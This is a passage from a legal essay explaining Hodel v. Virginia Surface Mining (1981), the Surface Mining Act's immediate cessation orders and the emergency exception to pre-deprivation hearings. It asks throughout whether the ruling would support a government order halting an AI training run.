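# Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981): closing a mine before a hearing, and whether the ruling would support stopping an AI training run

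## The lawsuit and the rule that a hearing normally comes first

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, the federal law on surface coal mining and the restoration of mined land. Under the Act, a federal inspector who finds a violation that puts the public or the environment in imminent danger must order the mine to stop at once. The mining company gets its hearing afterwards. Coal producers in Virginia argued that closing a mine before a hearing was unconstitutional, but the Court ruled that the inspector may order the closure first.

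The same question would arise if a government ordered an AI developer to halt a training run, the extended computation that sets a model's parameters, before the developer had any chance to object. *Hodel* is perhaps the closest precedent. Whether it would support such an order depends on exactly what the Court decided. That is hard to understand without first knowing the usual rule, that a hearing comes first, and how the mining orders depart from it.

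### Why the hearing usually comes first

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking away anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law." This clause requires federal officials to use fair procedures, which usually include a hearing where the affected person can answer the government's case before somebody with the power to decide it. Courts also read the clause as a limit on arbitrary laws, whatever procedures go with them. The Virginia plaintiffs made that argument too, but they lost it at trial and did not appeal that ruling, so the due process dispute that reached the Supreme Court was about procedure.

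A company under a stop order loses the use of its machines and its rights in the coal but still owns both, so it is not obvious that the order deprives it of property. For a small mine, though, losing that use can mean losing nearly everything. District Judge Glen Williams (1980) described a typical operator's position in *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*, the trial court's ruling in the same lawsuit. A strip mine with as few as five workers used equipment worth at least half a million dollars, mostly on credit, with payments due every month. If the mine stood idle, the lender could repossess the equipment and bad weather could make the pit unworkable, so an operator might go out of business before winning his case.

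Williams thought this set mine closures apart from the older cases in which the Supreme Court had let the government act before a hearing. Those cases included seizures of contaminated food, mislabeled vitamins and a yacht carrying marijuana. In his view, losing a whole business is a much more serious injury than losing a shipment of vitamins. The Supreme Court treated a closure as taking away a significant property interest and considered only when the hearing had to take place.

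Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote the Court's opinion, began his analysis of timing with the settled rule that due process ordinarily requires "some kind of hearing" before the government takes a significant property interest. The hearing need not be a full trial. Holding it first lets a company point out an inspector's mistake before losing much. If the company proves the mistake a month after the mine is closed, it has lost a month of production that reversing the order cannot restore.

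Holding a hearing first also has a drawback, because whatever worried the inspector continues while people argue about it. The Supreme Court had set out a test for weighing these concerns in *Mathews v. Eldridge* in the 1970s. A judge looks first at the private interest at stake, then at the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result and how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and finally at the government's interest, including the expense and trouble of the extra safeguards.

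Williams applied the test and found for the mining companies. He accepted that the public had a strong interest in stopping dangerous mines, but he saw no reason why the government could not bring the matter before a judge on two hours' notice. He pointed out that his own district had the heaviest weighted caseload per judge of any federal court and could still hear urgent matters within a few hours.

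This is probably the best argument in his opinion, because it offers an alternative to both an immediate order and a slow hearing. If a judge can hear both sides within a few hours, only a danger that cannot wait that long justifies skipping the hearing. Marshall did not address the proposal. Instead of working through the *Mathews* factors, he asked whether the mining orders fell within an established exception for emergencies, and concluded that they did.

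### Buffalo Creek and the Act

The emergency Congress chiefly had in mind was the collapse of a coal-waste dam above Buffalo Creek in Logan County, West Virginia, at about eight in the morning on 26 February 1972. About 132 million gallons of black water ran down the hollow over the next three hours, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *February 26, 1972*. The federal investigators' *1972 Buffalo Dam Report* records 502 houses and 44 mobile homes destroyed along about 17 miles of the valley.

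The Supreme Court put the toll at 124 dead and 4,000 homeless. Other death counts differ slightly, apparently because some bodies were missing for a long time or never found. Federal investigators had confirmed 114 deaths when they wrote. The West Virginia Office of the Governor's *The Buffalo Creek Flood and Disaster* (1973) counted at least 118 dead and seven missing, which add up to the 125 that the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) reports.

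A division of the Pittston Coal Company owned the dam. Pittston blamed heavy rain and called the flood "an act of God." State and federal investigators blamed the company for flagrant disregard of the residents' safety, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting.

Marshall found in the committee reports behind the Act that Congress saw the power to stop a mine immediately as critical, and meant it mainly to prevent disasters like the one at Buffalo Creek. That disaster is a strong example because a hearing held a week later can't protect people living below a dam that is about to fail.

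The power Congress granted also covers significant and imminent harm to land, air or water where nobody's life is at risk, unlike in the flood. Much of the damage that led Congress to regulate surface mining was slower. The Supreme Court quoted a House committee's estimate that acid drainage had ruined 11,000 miles of streams, along with the committee's complaints about lost forests and degraded farmland. The emergency reasoning is therefore less obviously right across all the cases the Act covers than it is for the flood.

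Congress began hearings on the law in 1968, and President Ford vetoed two versions before President Carter signed the Act on 3 August 1977. The Act created the Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSM) inside the Interior Department to write and enforce the rules.

The Act's standards took effect in two phases. In the interim phase, OSM enforced some of them directly. States could still issue permits and run their own inspections, but the Secretary of the Interior could not delegate federal enforcement to them. In the permanent phase, all the standards apply, and each state either gets its own program approved or has a federal one. The permanent program was not due to take effect until June 1980, so the Virginia plaintiffs challenged the interim one, which is why the inspectors in the case are all federal officials.

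### From Virginia to Washington

The Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association, a trade group of coal producers, filed the suit on 23 October 1978 with 63 of its member companies and four landowners. The Commonwealth of Virginia and the town of Wise joined them. Virginia Citizens for Better Reclamation, a citizens' group, and the town of St. Charles joined on the government's side.

The plaintiffs challenged the practice of closing mines before a hearing, but they objected mostly to the Act's rules for steep slopes, which require an operator to return a mined mountainside to roughly its original shape. About 95 percent of Virginia's strippable coal lies under slopes steeper than 20 degrees, and the companies said that nobody could restore such ground and still profit from the coal.

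In February 1979 the trial court issued a temporary injunction against enforcing much of the Act. *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus* (1979), the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of that order, records that the court already considered it a denial of due process for inspectors to stop a mine for 30 days without notice or a hearing. After a 13-day trial, Judge Williams gave his final judgment on 3 January 1980. He held that Congress could regulate surface mining, but that the steep-slope rules infringed the states' authority over land use. He also held that those rules and the Act's bans on mining in certain places took private property without compensation.

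He also barred OSM from issuing immediate stop orders until Congress gave its inspectors more objective criteria. He objected to orders issued without warning, and explained in a supplementary order on 21 January that the ban did not cover operators who had received a notice of violation and failed to correct the problem in the time allowed.

Williams refused to suspend his judgment while the government appealed. The Supreme Court suspended it instead, on the Secretary's application, so the injunction did not operate while the appeal was pending. The case went straight to the Justices without passing through a court of appeals, a route that federal law then provided when a court had struck down an Act of Congress in a suit against the government. Each side appealed the part it had lost. (The case has two names because the office of Secretary changed hands: Cecil Andrus held it when the suit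 began, and Donald Hodel was Acting Secretary when the Court heard argument.)

The Justices heard the Virginia case for just under an hour on 23 February 1981. Peter Buscemi argued for the government and Marshall Coleman, Virginia's Attorney General, for the other side. Buscemi listed due process among the issues at the start, but the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) contains no questions or answers about closing a mine before a hearing. The discussion covered interstate commerce, the rights of states and whether rock fill would stay in place on a Virginia mountainside.

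When Chief Justice Warren Burger pressed Buscemi for a concrete example of how surface mining affects commerce, Buscemi cited the Buffalo Creek flood. A justice then asked whether the loss of lives was a Commerce Clause issue. In the Virginia oral argument, at least, nobody examined the due process question or Williams's proposal for a two-hour hearing.

### The decision of 15 June 1981

All nine Justices voted to uphold the Act. On the issues other than due process, the Supreme Court held that Congress had a rational basis for finding that surface mining affects interstate commerce. It also held that the steep-slope rules respected the Tenth Amendment, which reserves undelegated powers to the states, because the rules governed private operators and did not require states to take part. Finally, it held that passing the Act had not in itself taken anyone's property, because no plaintiff had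 identified particular land that the law had made worthless.

Seven Justices joined Marshall's opinion: Burger, Brennan, Stewart, White, Blackmun, Powell and Stevens. William Rehnquist agreed only with the result. Three of the nine wrote separately, with reservations about issues other than the hearing. Rehnquist thought that the Court had described Congress's commerce power too broadly, and that a regulated activity must have a *substantial* effect on interstate commerce. Burger largely shared this concern but joined the opinion because he read it as keeping that requirement. Lewis Powell, a Virginian, warned that the steep-slope rules could seriously harm landowners in the state's seven westernmost counties, and he stressed that they could still bring claims for compensation.

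None of the three criticized the due process ruling. Eight Justices therefore endorsed its reasoning, and the ninth did not comment on it, which makes it a very strong precedent. The Environmental Law Reporter's *High Court Pens Sweeping Endorsement of Surface Mining Law* (1981) concluded that further due process challenges to the Act were unlikely to succeed, given the Court's approval of the Act's review procedures.

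### A challenge to the law as written

The ruling has an important limit because the plaintiffs brought a facial challenge, which claims that a law is invalid as written and that no official should enforce it against anyone. An as-applied challenge claims only that officials have used the law unconstitutionally in a particular case. Facial challenges are harder to win, because it isn't enough to show that the law has sometimes worked badly. A government that defeats one has shown that the law can operate fairly, but whether it did so at a particular mine remains open.

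The Virginia case had elements of both. A federal court in Washington, D.C., had already approved the same stop orders in 1978, when there was little experience of them, and the government argued that Virginia and the trade association, as parties to that earlier suit, could not raise the matter again. Williams let them proceed. He wrote that the earlier court had looked at how Congress designed the Act, while he was deciding whether the plaintiffs' rights had been violated "in the application of the act." He then relied on testimony about particular companies that inspectors had shut down. But he granted a facial remedy, halting all immediate stop orders until Congress changed the law.

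Because that remedy was so broad, the Supreme Court considered whether the procedure itself was, in Marshall's words, "incapable of affording due process," not whether an inspector should have issued a particular order. Evidence about individual mines could hardly meet that test, however badly their operators had been treated. The Court expressly allowed operators to return with as-applied compensation claims about specific land. On due process, it left open a narrower challenge, based on proof of a pattern of abuse by an agency.

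## What an immediate cessation order is and how it works

The power to close a mine before a hearing comes from section 521(a)(2) of the Surface Mining Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Mineral Lands and Mining* title. It applies when a federal inspector finds something that puts public health or safety in imminent danger, or that is causing, or can reasonably be expected to cause, significant, imminent harm to land, air or water. The inspector then "shall immediately order" the company to stop mining, or to stop the part of the operation causing the problem. This is called an immediate cessation order.

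The word "shall" means that an inspector who has made the finding must issue the order, even if the company promises to fix the problem quickly. OSM's *COALEX State Inquiry Report* (1986), which traces the section's history, describes a 1973 Senate bill that allowed the Secretary to issue such an order but did not require it. Senator Jackson, who introduced the bill, said that a company could have a hearing within three days of the order if it asked for one. By 1975, a House committee said that the inspector "must" order the closure.

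However, the duty begins only after the inspector makes the finding, and the finding requires judgment. Two inspectors could see the same wet patch on a dam and disagree about whether it is an emergency.

### A leaking dam above houses

Suppose an inspector finds water seeping through the face of a coal-waste dam, with houses in the valley below. The inspector must decide whether the danger is imminent, which roughly means it could hurt people outside the mine before the company could fix it. If it is, the inspector must issue a cessation order without waiting for a judge's approval or a response from the company.

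The order can cover the whole operation or only the relevant part. If the company is still pumping waste into the dam, it has to stop pumping. The plant that washes the coal might also have to stop if it has nowhere else to send its waste. Digging on another hillside that sends no waste to the dam could probably continue.

A real order can be quite narrow. On 13 January 2025, OSM ordered the South Fork Coal Company to stop hauling coal along one road on national forest land until it proved that it had a legal right to be there. The West Virginia Highlands Conservancy's *Federal regulators shut down illegal WV coal haul road* reports that the Interior Department later reopened the road at the company's request. (The Conservancy was one of the groups that had complained about the road, and it does not specify which kind of cessation order OSM used.)

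When stopping work won't completely remove the danger, the Act requires the government to add "affirmative obligations" to the order. A leaking dam, for example, stays dangerous after work stops because the water is still behind it, so the inspector might tell the company to lower the water level, strengthen the dam and keep somebody watching it overnight. OSM's current rules, in the *Federal Enforcement* part of the Code of Federal Regulations, require the work to remove the danger as quickly as is "physically possible" and the order to set a deadline. A company can't get the order canceled by showing that it is unable to comply. Inability can reduce the fine, but only if the inability didn't result from the company's own lack of diligence.

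Under OSM's rules, reclamation (restoring the land) and any other work meant to protect the public or the environment must continue during a cessation order unless the inspector orders otherwise. At the dam, this would cover the pumps and drains that keep the water down, since shutting them off might make the dam more dangerous. The Act itself lets the inspector stop "surface coal mining and reclamation operations," so on its face the order could halt restoration too.

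The inspector must put the order in writing and sign it. It has to describe, with "reasonable specificity," what is wrong, what the company must do about it, how long the company has, and which part of the mine the order covers. An order for the dam would need to describe the seepage, identify the dam and whatever is feeding it, and list the repairs with a date for each. The inspector can serve the order by handing a copy to the company's agent or to whoever seems to be in charge at the site, and the service is valid even if that person refuses to take it.

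If a company ignores the order and keeps mining, the Secretary can ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction from a federal district court. A judge may therefore become involved, but only after the company has disobeyed. Under the U.S. Code, a company that misses the deadline for correcting a violation also owes a civil penalty of at least $750 for each day the violation continues.

The order normally ends with abatement, which means the company has removed the danger or corrected the violation. Once an inspector determines that the company has fixed everything listed in the order, the inspector must terminate it by written notice. An inspector can also change or cancel an order for good cause, perhaps by letting the washing plant restart once the water level has fallen. An order that stops mining lapses after 30 days unless OSM holds a public hearing or the company gives up its right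 to one. If OSM holds the hearing and upholds the order, there is no further time limit, so the company stays closed for as long as the dam leaks. The company can still owe penalties for the violation after the order ends.

### How the inspector comes to be at the mine

All of this depends on an inspector being at the mine. Today that may well be a state official, because a state with an approved program normally regulates its own mines. State inspectors have the same duty to close mines, because the Act requires state programs to include sanctions "no less stringent" than the federal ones. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Cessation orders* rule copies the federal rule almost word for word, so a Virginia inspector at the leaking dam would have to do what a federal one would.

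Federal inspectors have kept their power as well. Section 521(a)(2) applies to "any Federal inspection," and the 1986 OSM report concluded that a federal inspector can order an immediate closure at any time, even in a state that runs its own program. (The report found the law less clear on lesser violations, where the Act lists particular kinds of federal inspection.)

But a federal inspector may not reach the mine immediately. When OSM hears of a possible violation in a state with its own program, it normally notifies the state and gives it ten days to act before inspecting the mine itself. OSM skips this step if the person reporting the violation provides "adequate proof" that the danger is imminent and that the state has failed to take appropriate action. To avoid the wait, a resident below the dam would therefore need evidence about both the leak and the state's response.

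OSM's *Rescission of the "Ten-Day Notices and Corrective Action for State Regulatory Program Issues" Rule* took effect on 23 March 2026, replacing a 2024 rule and mostly restoring one from 2020. At least fourteen states, state agencies and attorneys general had sued over the 2024 rule, arguing among other things that it made OSM ignore what state regulators already knew. OSM can now consider any readily available information, including information from the state, before it decides whether there is reason to believe that a violation exists. Anyone who requests a federal inspection must now also notify the state in writing first.

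OSM presented the change as a way to avoid duplicating the states' work. Critics say the change will make it harder for whistleblowers to get federal help with safety problems at coal mines, according to E&E News' *Interior nixes Biden-era mine safety rule*.

The 2026 rule did not change the regulation on cessation orders, 30 CFR 843.11, which OSM last amended in 2000. The new procedures make an exception for cases where 843.11 requires an order, and they keep the exception for proven emergencies. The change will probably matter most when a danger is real but the person reporting it can't yet prove that it is imminent. A federal inspector might then arrive later, or not at all, and a federal closure order requires an inspection.

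### A danger without a violation

Under the Act, the inspector must close the operation even if the company that owns the leaking dam has broken no rule. The company may have followed an approved design and met every condition of its permit, and then had three weeks of heavy rain.

Section 521(a)(2) applies when the inspector finds that "any condition or practices" or a violation creates the danger, so a dangerous condition is enough even without a violation. OSM's rule has the same alternatives, as did the House committee's 1975 explanation, which referred to a violation "or any other condition or practice."

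The Supreme Court's opinion describes the power more narrowly. Marshall wrote that the Secretary must order a closure on determining that the operation "is in violation of the Act" or of a permit condition, and that it also creates the danger. He left out conditions and practices. He also quoted the Act as saying "immediate danger" to the public, where the Act says "imminent." The U.S. Code records no amendment to the section since 1977, so the Act already said "imminent" at the time of the ruling. It looks like a copying mistake, since Marshall quoted the Act's definition of "imminent danger" three pages later.

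An immediate danger is usually already present, while an imminent one may still be a short time away. A dam that will probably fail next week, before anyone could repair it, is arguably an imminent danger but not an immediate one.

These slips probably don't narrow the ruling. The Court upheld the whole provision, and its reasons were the danger to the public and the need for speed, which are the same whether or not the company has broken a rule. But the Court never discussed closing a mine that had obeyed the law, so a company in that position could argue that the Court had not considered its case. This matters for AI because a training run could become dangerous without breaking any existing rule.

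### Slower orders for lesser violations

Most violations don't put anyone in immediate danger. For these, the inspector issues a notice of violation, which describes the problem and gives the company a reasonable time to fix it, normally no more than 90 days. The company can usually keep mining in the meantime. OSM can allow more than 90 days only for a few reasons, such as a strike, bad weather or a permit delay that wasn't the company's fault, and the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it qualifies.

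If the company misses the deadline, the inspector must immediately issue a cessation order for failure to abate, even without a finding of danger. By then the company has had a written warning and time to act on it, which is why Judge Williams's ban did not cover these orders.

An order from Colorado shows how different the two kinds can be. In September 2024, state regulators closed the New Elk Mine because the company had missed a 90-day deadline to supply proof of public liability insurance. The regulators did not have to show that the missing proof was about to hurt anyone. The order, in the Colorado Department of Natural Resources files, applied to all of the mine's surface and underground operations.

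So a cessation order doesn't necessarily mean that there was an emergency, or even that a working mine has closed. Coal River Mountain Watch (2025), a campaign group in West Virginia, counted at least 18 cessation orders that the state issued to the Lexington Coal Company on 21 November 2025. Twelve were for permits where the company wasn't mining coal. The other six covered the only two surface mines where it was mining.

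Regulators can also suspend or revoke a permit, which takes away the company's right to mine. Under the federal rules, OSM's Director must first find a pattern of violations that the company committed willfully or through carelessness. The Director can find a pattern based on two or more inspections within 12 months, after considering the number of violations and whether they were isolated. OSM then issues a "show cause" order, which requires the company to explain why it should keep its permit. If the company answers and asks for a hearing, OSM must give it 30 days' notice and hold the hearing before the company can lose the permit.

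This can take a long time. In October 2024, West Virginia gave Lexington two notices of violation at one site, including one for failing to clear vegetation from the face of a dam so that people could inspect it closely. The company did not correct the problems, so the state issued cessation orders in January 2025. In August, ten months after the first notices, the state ordered the company to show cause. The company had 30 days to respond, according to WOAY's *Lexington Coal to "Show Cause" After Chronic Violations*.

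The journalist Curtis Tate reported that another West Virginia mine, Bluestone Coal's Poca mine, received 13 notices of violation and 16 cessation orders in 12 months. A federal inspection also found mining there even though the state had not renewed the permit. The mine belonged to the family of Jim Justice, then the state's governor. The state suspended the permit on 8 January 2025, in an order that E&E News' *West Virginia suspends permit for coal mine tied to Justice family* quotes as taking effect "immediately." The mine had no further time once the state had decided, but that decision followed a year of warnings and orders.

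The Act thus requires a hearing before the government can revoke a company's permit, even though revocation is the heaviest of these penalties. An immediate cessation order comes before the hearing because the danger is too urgent to wait for one. The size of the company's potential loss does not determine which comes first.

### Mining without a permit

Mining without a valid permit is the one situation in which the inspector doesn't have to find a particular danger. Since 1982, OSM has treated unpermitted mining as something that can in itself be expected to cause significant, imminent environmental harm, so the inspector must close the mine at once, even if the streams nearby are still clean.

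The rule overturned *Claypool Construction Company v. OSM* (1980), in which the Interior Department's appeals board held that the lack of a permit was not enough to show significant, imminent harm. The next year, the board held in a second case that OSM could make an operator without a permit stop mining until he got one, but could not use a notice of violation for the missing permit to make him restore the land. OSM's *COALEX State Inquiry Report* (1985) explains that the new rule was meant to allow both the closure and the restoration.

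OSM gave its reasons in *Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation; Interim and Permanent Program Regulations* (1982). A company applying for a permit has to study the ground before it digs. Without those studies, OSM said, an operator usually "knows little, if anything, about the actual environmental consequences" of the mine. An inspector on site often can't discover them either, because the trouble may lie in underground water or unmapped old mine workings. Once the operator breaks into a flooded tunnel and releases toxic water, the damage may be permanent.

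This is a sensible argument for requiring permits, but it is less convincing as a reason to call every unpermitted mine an imminent threat, because some will be in places where nothing would have gone wrong. OSM said that in its experience such mines quickly led to significant harm, but it gave no figures.

OSM recognized that the inference doesn't always hold, and it wrote two exceptions. The first covers an operator who is continuing a previously permitted mine without a break and has filed a complete application for a new permit on time. OSM reasoned that the earlier permit and the new application reduce the risk. Some commenters objected that this would let companies mine without permission, which the Act forbids. OSM replied that the mining would still be unlawful, but the missing permit wouldn't be enough by itself for an immediate closure.

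The second exception covers mines that had operated lawfully without a permit during the interim phase because their state did not require one. West Virginia, for example, had not required permits for underground mines, which generally cause fewer environmental problems than surface mines. Under both exceptions, an inspector who finds an actual imminent harm must still close the mine.

Other commenters complained that OSM could now shut down a business without a hearing on whether it needed a permit. OSM answered that its policy would be to settle any doubt about its jurisdiction before issuing an order, and that the limits of its jurisdiction were easy to check. But OSM made this promise in its explanation, not in the rule itself, and did not say that the company would get a chance to argue the point. The rule does help companies in one way. Checking whether a mine has a permit is much simpler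 than judging whether a hillside is about to slip, so an inspector is less likely to get it wrong.

OSM proposed this rule on 1 December 1981, more than five months after the decision, so the Supreme Court did not approve it. The orders the Court upheld depended on an inspector finding an imminent danger or harm at a particular mine. A government could try to write a similar rule for AI that treats any training run without a license as an imminent danger, but it would have to defend that treatment with little support from *Hodel*.

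### Orders that protect the miners

A separate law, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, protects mine workers. Its inspectors work for the Labor Department's Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). When inspectors find an imminent danger, they determine how much of the mine it affects and order the company to remove everyone from that area except certain people the law allows to stay. Nobody else may go back in until an inspector determines that the danger is over.

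These withdrawal orders remove people from a mine, and production stops because nobody is left to do the work. People sometimes confuse them with cessation orders because both can close a mine immediately over an "imminent danger," but withdrawal orders don't cover damage to streams or farmland. A loose roof that threatens only the miners beneath it would call for a withdrawal order. The leaking dam might call for a cessation order to protect the houses, and also a withdrawal order if miners were working below the dam.

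A withdrawal order does not require a violation either. In *Utah Power & Light Company, Mining Division* (1991), the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission considered an order that an inspector had issued because the drivers of diesel scoops in an underground mine couldn't see well enough. The inspector had not accused the company of breaking any safety standard.

Under the Surface Mining Act, a company can ask for temporary relief, which suspends the order while the government reviews it. The miners' law is stricter on this point and forbids both the Commission and the courts from granting temporary relief from an imminent-danger withdrawal order. The company can have a hearing, but the mine area stays empty until the Commission decides or an inspector lifts the order. Congress may have thought that miners should not have to work in a place an inspector has found to be imminently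 dangerous while the company contests the order.

The same law has a different procedure for dangers that are not yet imminent. It applies when existing technology can't fix a dangerous condition and there is no reasonable assurance that further mining won't make the danger imminent. The Secretary of Labor can order people out of the mine only after the inspector issues a notice, the Labor Department investigates, and anyone with an interest has had a chance to ask for a public hearing.

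## When the government may act before a hearing

Marshall took only about two pages to explain why an inspector may close a mine before the company has had a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The government must ordinarily give a person some kind of hearing before it takes a significant property interest.
2. In an emergency, it may act first and hold the hearing afterwards.
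3. Protecting public health and safety is a paramount government interest, and it justifies acting first.
4. Immediate cessation orders deal with situations in which the government must act swiftly to protect public health and safety.
5. Immediate cessation orders therefore fall within the emergency exception.

Marshall separately considered two other questions on which the ruling depends: whether the Act's criteria are specific enough to control inspectors, and whether companies get a prompt and adequate hearing afterwards.

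He kept the main argument short partly because he thought Judge Williams had not disputed any of these principles and had objected only to the Act's criteria. That is a little unfair to Williams, who had also argued that closing a whole business was much more serious than the seizures in the older cases.

### Orders and general rules

Nobody in the case disputed that a hearing normally comes before the government acts. But this rule protects only people whom the government singles out. A legislature that raises everyone's taxes, for example, doesn't owe each taxpayer a hearing.

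The difference mattered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people sued over business closures and quarantines, and trial judges often cited *Hodel* in ruling against them. Aman, Penniman and Rookard (2025), in *Administrative Law and Process*, a supplement to a law school casebook, point out that most of these suits challenged general rules, which don't entitle anyone to an individual hearing. Several judges overlooked this more basic problem.

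*Hodel* becomes relevant when officials apply a rule to a particular person or business. For example, Pennsylvania closed all businesses except those it classified as "life-sustaining". The state's supreme court cited *Hodel* when it approved a procedure that let businesses contest their classification afterwards.

The same distinction would apply to AI. A law that paused every training run above a certain size would not require a hearing for each developer. An order against one developer, however, would raise the question in *Hodel* of whether the government may act before a hearing.

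### The cases behind the exception

Marshall cited eight earlier Supreme Court cases for the emergency exception. Two were about food and health. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city officials wanted to destroy poultry they considered rotten. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials seized a vitamin supplement because they thought its sales booklet was misleading.

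Two more cases came from the Second World War. *Yakus v. United States* (1944) concerned price limits on beef, and *Bowles v. Willingham* (1944) concerned limits on rents. Sellers and landlords could contest the limits only after they took effect.

Among the other cases, *Phillips v. Commissioner* (1931) upheld a law that let the tax authorities collect a dissolved company's unpaid taxes from a shareholder before a court had decided whether he owed them. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), regulators took control of a savings and loan association that they believed was badly managed. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), Puerto Rico seized a yacht after the authorities found marijuana on it. *Boddie v. Connecticut* (1971) doesn't really belong with the rest, because the state lost. The Court held that Connecticut could not shut poor couples out of the divorce courts by charging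 fees they couldn't pay, and it mentioned the exception for extraordinary situations only in passing.

Most of these cases involved no danger to anyone's life. Even in *Ewing*, which Marshall relied on most heavily, officials did not claim that the supplement was harmful. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Court had reviewed many of the same cases and found three features in common. The government was protecting an important public interest. It had a special need to act very promptly. And a government official, not a private party, had decided under a narrowly drawn law that the action was justified "in the particular instance."

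The exception is therefore wider than the word "emergency" suggests. The government doesn't have to show that a mine is as dangerous as a failing dam. That breadth also makes the exception harder to limit, since almost any agency can name an important interest and a reason to hurry.

The older cases also provide the best reply to Williams's point about the size of the loss. In *Fahey* the owners lost control of an entire financial institution, and the Court still allowed the hearing to come later. The comparison is imperfect because a savings and loan can keep operating under a government manager, while a closed mine earns nothing. Still, *Fahey* makes it hard to argue that the exception covers only shipments of goods.

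None of the eight cases was about a mine. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and West Virginia, had dealt with mine closures without a prior hearing in *Sink v. Morton* (1975), two years before Congress passed the Surface Mining Act. Marshall's discussion of due process does not cite that case.

Trial courts had also disagreed about the Act's own orders. The Washington, D.C., court approved them in 1978, and a federal court in Tennessee upheld them in June 1980, five months after Williams's final judgment. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus* (1980) records that the Tennessee court dismissed the whole suit, including the claim that inspectors had to give notice or a hearing first.

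### Harm to land and water when nobody is in danger

Marshall's premise that public safety is important enough to justify acting before a hearing is hard to dispute. He supported it with *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), in which the Court let Massachusetts suspend a driver's license before a full hearing because he had refused a breath test. Four justices had dissented in *Mackey*, including Marshall. In *Hodel* he cited both the majority and the dissent, because both had accepted that a real threat to safety can justify immediate action. They had disagreed about whether refusing a breath test was such a threat.

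However, the Act also protects the environment. If mud from a mine is about to bury a trout stream miles from the nearest house, the inspector must close the operation even though nobody is in danger. Marshall acknowledged this part of the Act when he described cessation orders as a compromise between the companies' wish to be heard and the government's interest in protecting "the public health and safety and the environment." In the next sentence he called public health and safety paramount, and he did not mention the environment again in that part of the argument.

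There are three good replies to this objection. First, the older cases let the government act before a hearing to collect taxes or hold down rents, so it can presumably do the same to save a stream. Second, a later hearing may come too late for the stream, since OSM's rules count environmental damage as significant only if it cannot be repaired immediately. Third, this was a facial challenge, so a few cases where the safety argument was weak were not enough to strike down the statute.

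If the government relies on these replies, though, it gives up Marshall's argument that the interest is paramount because lives are at stake. It has to argue instead that environmental protection is an *important* interest and that the harm would be hard to undo. That is probably enough, since the Court upheld the whole provision, and orders that protect only land or water are therefore lawful in principle. But the reasoning behind such orders is weaker, and a company facing one would have more room to argue that the government could have waited for a hearing.

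### Whether Congress can decide in advance what is an emergency

The Act allows cessation orders only when danger or harm is imminent, so the premise that they deal with urgent situations holds for every correctly issued order but not for one issued by mistake. If the dam was sound all along, the company was denied a prior hearing even though there was no emergency.

A mistake of that kind could not invalidate the statute in a facial challenge. In such a challenge, Congress's description is enough if the situation it describes would really require quick action.

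The Act requires an inspector to find the danger at a particular mine, which matches the third feature in *Fuentes*. *Hodel* therefore doesn't imply that Congress can create an emergency merely by declaring one. The ruling would offer much less support for a statute that declared all coal mines to be emergencies, because the inspector would have nothing to find.

Requiring a hearing just on whether there is an emergency would abolish the exception in practice. The official would have to hold a hearing to find out whether a hearing was necessary, and the dam might fail in the meantime. This is a convincing reason not to demand proof beforehand, but it doesn't settle what a court should do if the company proves later that the inspector was wrong.

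Marshall's argument for "swift" action shows that the government can't wait weeks when people are in danger, but it leaves open whether the government could wait two hours, which was how much notice Williams thought a judge would need. The best answer to Williams is that some dangers could cause harm within two hours, and that a hearing arranged that quickly might add little protection. The company would hardly have time to get its own engineer to the site, so the judge would often have to rely on the inspector's account. This answer is strong for a leaking dam but weaker for mud that will take days to reach a stream.

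The Supreme Court was stricter in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). The government had seized a man's house without a prior hearing, more than four years after police found drugs there. The Court held that the government may not seize land or buildings without a prior hearing unless it shows that milder measures would not protect its interests. Such measures included a restraining order, a bond, and a public notice that the property was the subject of a lawsuit.

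A house can't be moved out of reach as a yacht can, so the government had little reason to hurry. The case suggests that an agency invoking the exception should be ready to explain why something less drastic wouldn't have worked. It doesn't overrule *Hodel*, however, and an idle house is far less urgent than a collapsing dam.

### The balance that Marshall did not carry out

Marshall never cites *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the source of the three-part test Williams had relied on, in his discussion of due process, so it is unclear whether a judge should weigh the interests at all in an emergency.

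One explanation is that Marshall did the weighing without naming the test. Aman and colleagues read the passage as "a terse, implicit weighing of the factors at issue." This reading has some support, because Marshall mentioned the companies' legitimate wish to be heard, the danger of "erroneous deprivation" and the government's paramount interest, which correspond roughly to the three parts of the test. If so, explicit weighing would probably have led to the same result for a mine that threatens people's lives.

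The other possibility is that an emergency takes a case outside the test. The difference matters when the private loss is unusually large or an extra safeguard would be unusually easy to provide. A company might argue, for example, that an inspector should at least have telephoned a supervisor or listened to the mine's engineer for ten minutes. A judge who has to weigh the interests could accept that argument, but if the emergency alone settles the matter, the argument fails however sensible it is.

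Other decisions don't resolve this question. The Court had applied the *Mathews* test in *Mackey*, where the state won, and applied it again in *Good*, where the government lost, so the weighing can change the result. It seems safest to treat *Hodel* as strong authority where the danger is serious and delay would be harmful, and as weaker authority where a brief hearing would have done the public almost no harm.

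### How later courts check a claim of emergency

Since *Hodel*, judges have had to decide how to treat an owner's claim that there was no emergency in his case. Most of the leading decisions involve buildings. The owners sued city or state officials for damages after losing their property, so the courts had to decide whether an official had violated the Constitution, not whether to suspend an order.

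The most influential case is *Catanzaro v. Weiden* (1999), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In September 1994 a car crashed into a ground-floor bar in Middletown, New York. A police officer heard the building creak and saw a brick wall starting to separate. The city's commissioner of public works decided the building had to come down at once, and demolition began within two hours of the crash. The city later demolished the building next door, which shared a damaged wall.

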